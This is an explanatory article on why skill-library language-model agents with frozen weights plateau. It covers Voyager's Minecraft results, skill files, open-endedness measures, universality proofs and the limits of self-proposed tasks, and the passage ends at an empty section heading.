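# Plateaus and Ceilings in Open-Ended Language-Model Agent Learning

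## How an agent with fixed weights accumulates skills

A language-model agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command, editing a file or moving a character in a game. The code around the model, called the harness, gives the model tools and a memory, and adds the result of each action to the model's next input. Some agents also build up abilities over time by setting themselves tasks, saving the procedures that worked and reusing them. Researchers call such a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new and that an observer can learn from, though stricter formal definitions also exist. The progress of these agents tends to level off, and any of the separate steps in their learning can be the cause.

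A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that afterwards determine how the model turns input into output. A frozen model is one whose weights stay the same while the agent learns. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, supply a notation that makes clear where this leaves room for learning. For an agent with a single model it reduces to

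Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W)

where Γ is the control code, ψ the language model underneath (the base model), C the context, meaning the prompt and any memory, and W the tools. A learning rule f takes the current system, the record τ of what it just did and the feedback r, and returns a changed system: Π′ = f(Π, τ, r). Freezing the model adds the condition ψ′ = ψ. Everything the agent learns then has to sit in its context, its tools or its control code.

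A model with frozen weights can still adapt during a task by picking up patterns from the examples, instructions and error messages in its input. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only as long as the text stays in the input. A skill library makes the adaptation last longer, because the harness stores useful procedures outside the model and puts them back into the input when a similar task comes up. Each stored procedure, whether code or plain-language instructions, is called a skill.

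### The learning loop

With small variations, agents of this kind repeat five steps.

1. The agent proposes a task, usually by asking the base model what to try next.
2. It attempts the task, often several times, with feedback after each failure.
3. It judges whether the attempt succeeded. The judge can be a program, a person or another call to a language model.
4. After a success, it writes the procedure into the library together with a description.
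5. On later tasks it searches the library and loads the skills that look relevant.

*Selm* (2026), a method for managing skill libraries, defines r(L, x) as the score on task x with library L and a frozen model M. Because M never changes, a lasting rise in the score has to come from L. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) describes the step from one version of the library to the next as the agent's learning rule, and the judge as a selection mechanism.

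On a graph of that score against the agent's experience, a plateau is a stretch where more experience brings little or no measured improvement. A ceiling is a level that the system cannot pass, however long it runs, unless somebody changes one of its parts. The graph is enough to identify a plateau, but identifying a ceiling also requires an argument about which part sets the limit, because the claim covers all longer runs too.

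For single tasks, the usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a task one time in ten will solve it within four attempts about 34% of the time. An agent that stores its successes can benefit from this, because one lucky success may become a procedure that works nearly every time. If p is zero, extra attempts produce nothing to store, at least until the agent gains other skills that make success possible.

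### Voyager

The standard example is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft using GPT-4, the leading language model of the time, without training its weights. GPT-4 is weak by current standards, so Voyager's scores are outdated. Later systems still follow its design, though, and its experiments tested that design by removing one component at a time.

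Minecraft has no fixed goal, but a player needs wooden tools to get stone ones, stone tools to get iron ones, and iron tools to get diamond ones. Voyager received the game state as text (inventory, nearby blocks, health, position) and acted by writing JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, a software library that controls a Minecraft character.

GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself. Its prompt gave a broad aim, to discover as many diverse things as possible, and listed the agent's current state and the tasks it had completed or failed. GPT-4 then had to propose one next task that was novel but not too hard. Wang and colleagues call this the automatic curriculum. At first they included only core inventory items, equipment, nearby blocks and position in the prompt, and they added details such as hunger and time of day after the agent had completed 15 tasks.

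For each task, GPT-4 wrote a program and the harness ran it. The harness then passed any JavaScript interpreter errors and messages from the game, such as a notice that the agent needed 7 more iron ingots, to GPT-4 for the next round. In the self-verification step, a second instance of GPT-4 acted as critic. It judged whether the agent's resulting state met the task and, if not, suggested what to do differently. After four failed rounds, the harness put the task on the failed list and asked for a new one, though the curriculum could return to the old task later.

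When the critic accepted a program, the cheaper model GPT-3.5 wrote a short description of it. An embedding model turned the description into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meaning, and the library stored the program under that vector. For each new task, GPT-3.5 wrote a general suggestion, which the harness combined with feedback from the game to form a query. The harness then added the five programs with the closest descriptions to GPT-4's prompt. In a check on 309 samples, Wang and colleagues found that the right program was among the top five results 96.5% of the time and ranked first 80.2% of the time.

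In Voyager, new programs can call old ones, so simple skills become parts of complicated ones. The design also avoids catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities that often occurs when training adjusts a network's weights for new tasks. As *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) explains, Voyager adds new skills without modifying the existing ones.

In three runs of 160 prompting iterations each, Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of about 63. That was 3.3 times as many as the best competing agent, AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals. The count is generous because it treats oak planks and birch planks as separate items. One of the three Voyager runs reached the diamond level, after 102 iterations, and none of the competing agents did.

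### What each part contributed

Wang and colleagues then removed or replaced one component at a time. The item count fell by 93% with a random curriculum. This curriculum drew its tasks from 101 items that Voyager had collected, so the full agent could complete nearly all of them, but it lacked a sensible order. A fixed list of tasks written by people also did worse than the automatic curriculum, but that list had ten steps and aimed only at mining a diamond, so it is a weak baseline for collecting diverse items.

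Without self-verification, the count fell by 73%. Bad programs entering the library may explain part of the drop. Wasted rounds probably explain another part, because without a critic the agent used all four rounds on every task, including those it had solved in the first.

The most direct test of the base model compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 for writing the programs. The agent obtained 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4. Both versions used GPT-4 for the curriculum and critic, so the gap reflects only the ability to write working code.

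Without the skill library, the agent tended to plateau late in a run. The table shows the average number of iterations to reach each goal and the number of successful runs out of three. For the last four goals, Wang and colleagues placed the agent in a new world with an empty inventory.

| Goal | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 (3/3) | 7 (3/3) |
| Stone tool | 11 (3/3) | 9 (3/3) |
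| Iron tool | 21 (3/3) | 29 (3/3) |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1/3) | not reached (0/3) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 (3/3) | 36 (2/3) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 (3/3) | 30 (3/3) |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 (3/3) | 27 (3/3) |
| New world: compass | 18 (3/3) | 26 (3/3) |

Most of this evidence is about speed. In the new world, the library cut iterations by 22% to 47%, but GPT-4 still succeeded in 11 of 12 runs without it. The only evidence that the library let the agent do things it otherwise could not is one diamond tool, one diamond pickaxe and the shape of the late curve. The library added more to what AutoGPT could do. AutoGPT failed all 12 runs on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library.

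Three runs are also too few to estimate how often rare events happen. One success in three is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. At up to four rounds per task, 160 iterations cover between 40 and 160 tasks, and they don't show whether a rising curve would soon flatten or a flat one would rise again. Minecraft has a finite number of items, so a count of unique items must eventually stop growing even for a perfect player.

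Another problem with Voyager's results is that GPT-4 already knew Minecraft from its training data. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) splits an agent's chance of success into S = C·R·E + G and applies the formula to obtaining rotten flesh, which zombies drop. C is the chance of seeing a zombie, R the chance of then realising that zombies drop rotten flesh, and E the chance of then killing one; G covers success by any other route. The realisation was trivial for GPT-4, whereas a newcomer to the game would have to find out what zombies drop. Voyager's results therefore show how well an agent can use existing knowledge, but they are poor evidence about discovery in an unfamiliar world.

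### Skill files

The skill format that has since spread most widely is simpler than a vector database. Each skill is a folder with a text file named SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions. Some folders also hold scripts or reference documents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts the project. Jones reported in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's October 2026 announcement, that the format had spread to more than 70 agent platforms, with over a million published skills and nearly 280 million installations.

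The format's website, Agent Skills, describes loading in three stages. At startup the model sees only the name and description of each available skill. If a task matches a description, the model reads the full file. It then follows the instructions, running scripts or opening other documents as needed. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a skill for PDF documents. The skill's main file points to a second file about filling in forms, which Claude opens only when there is a form to fill in. It also points to a Python script for extracting form fields, which Claude can run without reading the code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, loads skills in much the same way. According to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, Codex starts with each skill's name, description and file path, and loads the instructions only when it decides to use the skill.

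In Voyager, a similarity search chose five programs and added them to the prompt whether GPT-4 needed them or not. With skill files, the base model chooses which skills to load, and it may choose none. It bases this choice, called routing, on only a name and a short description of each skill, which is one reason routing can fail in large libraries.

Who writes the skills has also changed. Voyager wrote every skill in its library, but people still write most skills by hand, according to *EvoSkill* (2026). A skill that people wrote or edited is called a curated skill. When Anthropic introduced the format, it hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate their own skills, and some products now do part of this. For example, *Extend Claude with skills*, the manual page for Anthropic's coding agent, lists a command that has Claude get a software project running from a clean environment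 and record the steps that worked. Research on the subject has grown sharply. Of the 124 papers in Li's survey, 2 date from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

### Where growth can stall

Voyager's published prompts and programs contain examples of most of the ways the loop can stop producing gains. Some problems start with the task proposals. GPT-4 occasionally proposed obtaining a copper sword, which does not exist in the game. Because the critic could process only text, the designers also instructed GPT-4 to avoid all placing, building, planting and trading, which excluded many sensible tasks from the curriculum. *VoyagerVision* (2025) later added image input to the design.

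An attempt can fail in all four rounds, in which case no skill is added to the library. GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as fuel, which the game does not allow, and it sometimes called functions that did not exist.

The critic can reject successes and accept failures. It sometimes did not accept spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider, and this kind of error discards a working skill. An example in its prompt also treats a full hunger bar as proof that the agent has eaten, although the bar is also full if the agent was never hungry. Some later systems use a stricter test. In ASPIRE, a robot-programming system described in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a repair enters the shared library only after a fresh verifier agent has reproduced its success.

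Even a correct verdict that a program worked applies only to the run that was checked. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 for generic, reusable functions, yet their sample programs include one that mines exactly ten blocks of deepslate and one that smelts exactly five pieces of iron. Another sample, for crafting wooden planks, mines a log if the agent has none, but it doesn't check the inventory again and tries to craft planks of an undefined type. The program works only if the agent already has a log, and a single test from that starting point would not reveal the bug. The skills that get saved also depend on the model. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-4o accumulated narrow skills that it seldom reused, whereas the newer GPT-5.3-Codex kept a more compact library and used it more often.

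A sound skill is useless if the agent does not find it. Voyager's 160 iterations could yield at most 160 programs, so it never had to search a large library within one run. It also had no routine for cleaning up its library. Stale, duplicate and contradictory skills can pile up if none are removed, so *Selm* lets its agent edit, downvote and delete skills as well as add them. Bugs can also spread between skills, since any later program that calls the plank-crafting skill inherits its bug.

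Voyager's learning loop does not change its control code or GPT-4's weights. If either of them sets the limit, more practice will not raise it.

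## What unbounded growth would mean and how to test for it

Voyager's item count could rise only until the agent had found every item in the game. A better measure would have no such limit and would exclude trivial growth, such as an agent saving the same procedure under a thousand names. Researchers in artificial life, who build simulated populations that evolve, have worked on this problem since the early 1990s, and several of their measures also apply to agents with skill libraries.

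### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) defines open-endedness for any system that produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, …, such as programs, game strategies or skills. An observer studies the artifacts up to time t and predicts a later one, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E stands for its average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

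- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that an observer who stops studying at time t will always encounter later artifacts that are harder to predict. Learnability means that studying more of the history always makes a given future artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns the statistics of static, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, the observer keeps seeing new things, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the system fails the learnability condition. An agent that filled its library with random code would fail in much the same way.

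Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace finds nothing new in them. The observer must choose the loss without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore the system's output, invent other artifacts and call the system open-ended because of those.

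The definition also allows for a time limit. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, kept gaining new abilities for about a month before novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call it finitely open-ended over that horizon, and attribute the leveling off to the limited variety of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network.

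By the same definition, a language model trained on a fixed dataset is not open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, because the observer eventually has nothing left to learn. Hughes and colleagues add that this argument fails once the model's input can change. An agent could in principle keep combining known concepts in new ways, if something outside the model checks which combinations work. Agents with skill libraries are systems of this kind, so the definition alone does not determine whether they are open-ended.

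A system can meet both conditions and still grow very little. The loss ℓ(t, T) = 1 − 1/(T − t + 1) satisfies them, but it never exceeds 1, and the extra surprise in each later artifact shrinks towards zero. The definition also does not measure usefulness, so an agent could be open-ended while its score stayed flat on held-out tasks, which researchers keep out of learning and use only for testing.

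### Counting innovations that last

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard's activity statistics rest on the idea that a useful innovation persists. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, divide an evolving system into components, such as genotypes, and give each component a counter aᵢ(t) that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. They then compute:

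- diversity D(t), the number of components present
- mean activity Ā(t) = Σ aᵢ(t) / D(t)
- new activity A_new(t) = (1/D(t)) Σ aᵢ(t), where the sum covers only components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁

The threshold a₀ screens out components that have not lasted long enough to show an advantage, and a₁ excludes old ones. To set the thresholds for a simulation, Bedau and colleagues run a "neutral shadow" alongside it. Births and deaths happen at the same times in the shadow, but the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. Components in the shadow survive by luck, so a component in the simulation has to outlast most of them before its survival counts as evidence of an advantage.

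When new activity is zero, the system has stopped adapting. When new activity stays positive but total activity, D × Ā, is bounded, innovations keep arriving but only replace older ones. Growth is unbounded when new activity stays positive and total activity rises without limit. Bedau and colleagues found unbounded growth in the fossil record but not in Echo, a simulation in which agents fight, trade and mate. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because they ran no shadow for the fossils and took a family's mere presence in the record as evidence that it was well adapted.

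Channon, in *Passing the ALife test*, reported that a simulation called Geb passed, and then looked for faults in the test. Over six million time steps, the shadow had drifted far from the population it was supposed to mirror. Mean activity was also a poor measure, because when diversity is bounded, a single component that never disappears makes the mean grow forever. Geb's median activity relative to its shadow appeared bounded, but Channon did not trust that result either, because the shadow had drifted. Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, built toy models to pass the test and concluded from their "underwhelming success" that its requirements were too weak. Channon disputes that the models passed. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) nevertheless defends the test as the best method available, while noting that few researchers use it.

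Persistence is an even weaker sign of value in a skill library, because an unused file can stay on disk forever. A skill's counter should therefore go up only when the agent uses the skill successfully. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of evolving patterns in a simulated world, makes a related correction by giving a component credit only while its share of the population is rising. A reasonable shadow for a skill library would be an agent that loads its skills at random, with the same model and number of attempts.

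### Counting new problems solved

Another approach is to count the new problems a system creates and solves. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) studies an algorithm that generates obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. Unlike Voyager, POET changes its agents' weights as they learn. Its progress measure, ANNECS (accumulated number of novel environments created and solved), counts a new course if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the walkers produced so far in the run, and if some walker eventually crosses it. The count therefore stops rising if the algorithm produces only courses that its walkers can already cross, or only impossible ones.

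The original POET described its terrain with a few hand-picked numbers, such as the height of stumps and the width of gaps, and its count flattened after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version generated terrain with small neural networks, which could produce far more shapes, and its count rose almost linearly until the runs ended at 60,000 iterations. Wang, Lehman and colleagues conclude that the original had run out of new courses. That is plausible, but the enhanced version also changed how the algorithm measured novelty and moved walkers between courses, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new terrain.

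The enhanced version slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations. Wang, Lehman and colleagues attribute this to harder courses taking longer to learn, not to a shortage of new ones. They still expect the count to flatten eventually, because such a walker can physically cross only so many courses.

For an agent with a skill library, the equivalent would be the number of tasks it proposed, could not solve with its existing skills, and later solved. This measure would not count duplicate skills. It would, however, count a slight variation on an old task the same as a new kind of task, so it would still need a separate check on variety.

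### Systems that never repeat

A deterministic system with N possible states must return to an earlier state within N steps if nothing disturbs it from outside, and from then on it repeats itself. *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2017) calls this limit the Poincaré recurrence time, t_P. Part of a larger system shows unbounded evolution if its states, or the rules that change them, go longer than t_P without repeating. In one example, a system with six states goes 13 steps before it repeats because an outside influence keeps switching its rule. The paper also requires innovation, meaning that no isolated system with a fixed rule could have produced the same sequence of states.

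The simulations connected a row of cells, the "organism", to a second row that served as its environment. In the most scalable design, the organism's rule depended on both its own state and the environment's. When the organism had seven cells, about 1% of the sampled runs met the definition with an environment of the same size, and about 5% with one two and a half times as large.

On this definition, an isolated deterministic agent with a frozen model and a finite disk cannot evolve without bound. This limit has no practical importance, because a single kilobyte of changeable memory has 2^8000 (about 10^2408) possible states, so an agent could keep producing new states for far longer than anyone could run it. Biology gives a similar reason not to infer a plateau from finiteness alone. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* points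 out that the biosphere is finite and its physical and chemical mechanisms have hardly changed in roughly 4 billion years, yet it shows no clear sign of saturation.

A system can also easily pass a non-repetition test without learning anything. For example, a program that counts upwards forever never repeats. *PEPA* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to a four-legged robot whose goals come from a language model. It argues that the robot meets the definition if it generates an unbounded sequence of distinct goals and never repeats the corresponding behaviour. But a finite trial cannot show that a sequence of goals is unbounded, and the paper leaves out the separate requirement of innovation.

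### A frozen model can run any program

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved that frozen weights do not limit what an agent can compute if it has unlimited external memory. A deterministic language model that reads inputs of bounded length is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Adding an external memory that the model can read and write without limit lets it simulate any algorithm.

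The proof uses Flan-U-PaLM 540B, an early Google model, to simulate a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a finite table of rules, and a universal one can carry out any computation given the right program on its tape. The machine in the proof has 15 states and two symbols.

1. A small program fetches the prompt for the machine's current state from memory and inserts the symbol at the current position on the tape.
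2. The model returns a line of text that gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In state A with a 0 on the tape, for example, it has to write 0, move right and go to state B.
3. The small program copies these values into memory and starts the next step.

Because the rule for one state ignores the symbol, only 29 different prompts can occur. Schuurmans ran all 29 with the model's randomness switched off, and each answer was correct. If every step is correct, the whole simulation is correct, however long it runs.

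Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, acknowledged that the surrounding program had done some of the work. They removed that program and used the model's own growing output as the tape. With a single fixed prompt, Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 correctly applied all 2,027 rules of another universal system. This version still needs output of unlimited length.

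The theorem only requires the model to apply a short list of if-then rules without mistakes, though even that took effort in 2023. Schuurmans reports that some models failed, and that Flan-U-PaLM could not reliably handle rules of the form "if, then, else". More importantly, a person wrote the prompts and would also have to write any program on the tape, so the theorem doesn't show that the model could come up with a useful program itself. Computation also can't supply missing facts about the world, such as what a zombie drops in Minecraft. It would be slow as well, since a billion steps at one model call per second would take about 32 years.

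### A fixed goal has a highest score

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, argue that learning towards a fixed goal must level off. They take a goal together with its domain D, the set of all experience relevant to it. P(E) is the best score that a learner could reach from a body of experience E within D. They assume that

- more experience never hurts: if E is part of E′, then P(E) ≤ P(E′)
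- the score has an upper limit

As an agent accumulates experience E₁ ⊆ E₂ ⊆ …, its scores P(E₁), P(E₂), … never fall and never exceed P*, the highest possible score. The scores therefore converge, and the gains must shrink towards zero. More computing power does not raise P*, which depends only on the domain.

The mathematics up to this point is sound, but Hegelich and colleagues also state that every growing stream of experience gets arbitrarily close to P* in a finite number of steps, which does not follow from their two assumptions. Suppose a goal counts mining and building equally, skill at one does not help with the other, and the agent only practises mining. Its score converges to 50% while P* is 100%. Voyager's designers set up something similar when they told GPT-4 to avoid building tasks. An agent's experience has to cover the domain for its score to get near P*, and nothing guarantees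 this when the agent chooses its own tasks.

P(E) describes an ideal learner and assumes that more experience never hurts, but a real agent may save a bad skill and do worse afterwards. The upper limit depends on the performance measure. A percentage can't exceed 100, but the number of different problems solved has no such limit unless the supply of problems is finite.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. A score of 1 − 1/ln k after k tasks approaches 100%, but it would reach only 93% after a million tasks and 96% after a trillion, so nobody would observe it reaching that limit.

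The argument applies only while the goal stays the same. If the agent adopts a new goal, other experience becomes relevant and the highest possible score can change. Hegelich and colleagues note that inventing goals may only postpone the end of growth. If an agent forms new goals by combining a finite stock of old ones with "and", "or" and "not", it will eventually run out of distinct goals. Voyager chose its own tasks, but its broad aim and the game it played never changed.

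### What someone could program and what the agent finds

The universality theorem and the saturation argument are compatible because the theorem is about the range of possible programs, while the argument is about the score on one goal. An ordinary computer can run any algorithm, but a program that sorts lists cannot do better than sorting every list correctly.

Let R(L) be the frozen model's average score on a set of tasks when it has library L, and let L_k be the library the agent has written after k tasks. The best score anyone could achieve by writing a library for the model is the upper limit of R(L) over all possible libraries. The agent working alone can reach at most the upper limit of R(L_k) over the libraries it writes, which may be much lower. The theorem implies that the best possible library could contain a program for any computable task, given enough memory and time, but it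 does not establish whether the agent will find that library.

Blind search is too slow to find useful programs of even modest length. There are about 10^30 programs of 100 bits, and testing them all at a billion per second would take 40 trillion years. An agent has to rely on its base model to suggest promising candidates, so the weights can limit which programs it discovers even though it could run any of them. Researchers can measure part of the gap between what an agent discovers and what it could use by giving a stalled agent curated skills. If its score jumps, the frozen model was able to use better skills than the agent had written.

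### Why a flat curve is not yet a ceiling

Suppose an agent's count of solved tasks follows one of two curves from its 20th attempt onwards. In the first, the count after n attempts is 100n/(n + 60), which never reaches 100. In the second, it is 25 + 16 log₂(n/20), which adds 16 tasks with every doubling of n and grows without bound.

| Attempts | Saturating curve | Logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
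| 20 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 40 | 41 |
| 80 | 57 | 57 |
| 160 | 73 | 73 |
| 640 | 91 | 105 |
| 1,600 | 96 | 126 |
| 16,000 | 99.6 | 179 |

Between 20 and 160 attempts, the curves are never much more than one task apart. Voyager's three runs of 160 iterations ended with counts that differed by as much as nine items, and noise of that size would hide the difference. Repeating the short run would help little, because small adjustments could bring the curves even closer. A run four times as long would separate them by about 14 tasks.

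The logarithmic curve also looks flat over a short, late stretch. It gains about 0.14 tasks between attempts 15,900 and 16,000, so an observer would most likely see no progress even though growth never stops. Plotting the results against the logarithm of experience avoids this problem because logarithmic growth then appears as a straight line.

A curve can also be flat for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability to learn. The test may have no tasks left for the agent to learn, either because the agent already solves nearly all of them or because the remaining ones are faulty. Adding harder tasks of the same kind would show whether this is the case.

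Growth may also stop because the budget is too small. If later tasks need ten attempts and the harness stops after four, the library stops growing even though the agent could learn more. Enhanced POET slowed slightly for a related reason, with each iteration producing less progress as the courses became harder. Progress can therefore look different when plotted against total computation than when plotted against the number of tasks.

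Noise can hide real gains as well. An agent that solves 70% of tasks will score between about 61% and 79% on most tests of 100 tasks. To detect an improvement of two percentage points at two standard errors, researchers would need roughly 4,200 tasks in each of two independent tests. Using the same tasks both times usually reduces that number, because differences in task difficulty cancel out.

Even a long, genuine plateau can end. According to *Diversity Evolution*, the diversity of marine animals levelled off during the Paleozoic era, between about 540 and 300 million years ago, and then grew at an accelerating rate after the end of the Permian period. Someone who measured diversity only during the plateau could easily have mistaken it for a ceiling.

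### Tests for the evidence

No finite experiment can prove that an agent will grow forever, but experiments can show how long growth lasts and which part of the system limits it. Good evidence about skill-library agents should meet the following tests.

1. The researchers measure progress on held-out tasks and compare the agent with the same frozen model without a library. Both get the same number of attempts and the same amount of computation, so that extra tries do not pass for learning.
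2. The experiment continues for several doublings of experience after the curve seems to flatten, and the researchers repeat it often enough to report the spread between runs.
3. The test still contains tasks that a better agent, or the same agent with curated skills, can solve.
4. The researchers decide in advance what counts as new, and they check that new skills raise the score more than randomly chosen ones do.
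5. A claim that one part sets the ceiling comes with an experiment that changes only that part. If a stronger base model lifts the plateau while a larger library or budget does not, the model is the likely limit.

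## What the base model can solve, propose and judge

In most skill-library agents, the base model attempts the tasks, proposes many of them and often judges whether an attempt succeeded. It can limit the agent's progress in each role.

### How rare a success can be

Voyager limits the model to four attempts per task. If the model solves a task in 30% of independent attempts, it has a 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% chance of producing a procedure to store. If it solves the task in only 1% of attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁴ = 4%.

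Returning to a task later helps, because a task with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average to solve, or about 3 for the easier task and 100 for the harder one. An agent can therefore learn a task with a 1% success rate, though slowly, but a one-in-a-million task is out of reach on any realistic budget. An agent that meets tasks of mixed difficulty will save the easy skills early and then need more and more attempts for each new one, so its learning curve flattens even if no task has a success rate of zero.

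The calculation applies to one task at a time, and an average over many tasks can hide some that the model never solves. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested agents on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank. Without memory, the open-weight model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of its trials. If it had had a 6.4% chance on every task, it would have solved about 22 tasks at least once in four trials each. It solved only 13 because its successes were concentrated on the same few tasks.

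Feedback between attempts can raise the chance of success, depending on what it contains. Tablan and colleagues let the agent write lessons into a memory after each trial. When told only whether the trial had succeeded, the agent solved 5 of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large had never solved without memory. When also given the correct sequence of actions after each failure, it solved 22. So for about a quarter of these tasks, the model could carry out a solution that it rarely found by itself. The other 62 stayed unsolved even with corrections, either because the agent did not retrieve the right lesson or because it could not apply it.

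### Splitting a task into steps

Some tasks that a model rarely completes consist of steps that it completes fairly often. Suppose a task has five sequential steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. It completes the whole task in 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of attempts, so the first success takes about 410 attempts on average. If the agent can practise the steps separately and save each one, it needs about 3.3 attempts per step, or about 17 in all.

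Splitting a task into steps works only if the agent can start each step without repeating the earlier ones and can check each step separately. The saved steps must also be reliable, since five steps that each succeed independently 90% of the time will all succeed only 59% of the time. If the model never succeeds at one of the steps, it can't complete the task. The base model usually also has to find the right way to split the task.

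*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (Zhang, Ge et al., 2026) builds this kind of practice into RATs, a system that writes programs for robots. RATs checks each step of a plan and keeps the parts that work. If one action keeps failing, such as a difficult grasp, a separate agent practises only that action and returns a reusable routine. After practising tasks it chose itself, RATs completed 43.8% of the test tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a simulated robot benchmark. CaP-Agent0, a simpler agent that had not practised, completed 23.2%.

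That comparison also includes the effect of RATs' additional planners and checkers. When Zhang and colleagues gave the saved skills to CaP-Agent0 and tested it in another simulator, its success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points. This is a better estimate of what the skills add by themselves, although it also depends on how well they transfer between simulators.

Splitting a question into subtasks helps less when the model lacks a fact. In *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a research agent uses GPT-4.1 as a planner to divide a question into subtasks, and o4-mini works through them with web search and other tools. Adding the planner raised the average score for matching the reference answer from 60.7% to 72.2% on a collection of general-knowledge questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the score rose only from 15.8% to 17.4%. Zhou and colleagues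 attribute the poor results on expert questions to missing domain knowledge in the model. Some of the gain on the general questions may also come from GPT-4.1's knowledge, since the planner was a different model from the one working through the subtasks.

### Choosing what to practise

A task that the model always solves adds little to the library, and one that it never solves adds nothing. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a score for proposed tasks, p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is highest at p = 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. It ignores novelty, so a proposer could keep getting the highest score by repeating a task that the model solves half the time.

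RATs multiplies a similar term by a measure of novelty. For each candidate task, it computes

score = novelty × 4r(1 − r)

where r is a cautious estimate of the average success rate of the skills that the task needs. The novelty of using a skill on a particular object is 1/√(N + 1), where N is the number of earlier attempts at that combination. It starts at 1 and drops to one half after three attempts. Because r comes from the skills' separate records, a task that combines familiar skills in an impossible way can still score well.

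A more direct test of difficulty is to let the model try the task. Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, do this for agents that operate software. An explorer agent looks around the software, proposes a task and completes it to show that it is possible. A solver agent then attempts the same task. The task counts as too easy if the solver succeeds on its first three attempts, and too hard if it fails eight times. In either case the explorer revises the task, up to five times. After each failure before the eighth, another agent writes a short lesson for the solver's next attempt.

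Edy and colleagues then compared lessons from these self-made tasks with lessons from each benchmark's human-written training tasks. The table shows success rates on separate test tasks.

| Benchmark | No memory | Self-made tasks | Human-written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (everyday apps) | 44.3% | 60.2% | 60.8% |
| τ²-bench (retail customer service) | 57.5% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 31.7% | 36.0% | 40.0% |

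Using self-made tasks lowered scores by at most 4 points, so task proposals were not the main limit here. However, the runs had only 30 to 90 practice sessions, and the explorer used a larger model than the solver, so these results do not show how well a single model can set its own tasks over a long run.

There is evidence that a model given no tasks falls back on what is common in its training data. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let an agent based on Qwen3-4B, a small model, choose its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs that test for square numbers. Sometimes it failed to record a finished task and proposed it again in the next run. Recording the task, action and outcome together produced the most variety. The study describes what the agent did but gives no counts, and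 larger models may do better.

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) found that agents without an assignment followed patterns specific to each model rather than exploring at random. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents 100 steps to explore an environment freely and found that open-source models explored little. Without an objective measure of success, proposals can swing between trivial and far too difficult, according to *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026). *SoK* (2026) notes that current systems still depend on preset curricula or human demonstrations to start finding skills.

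### Proposals that narrow over time

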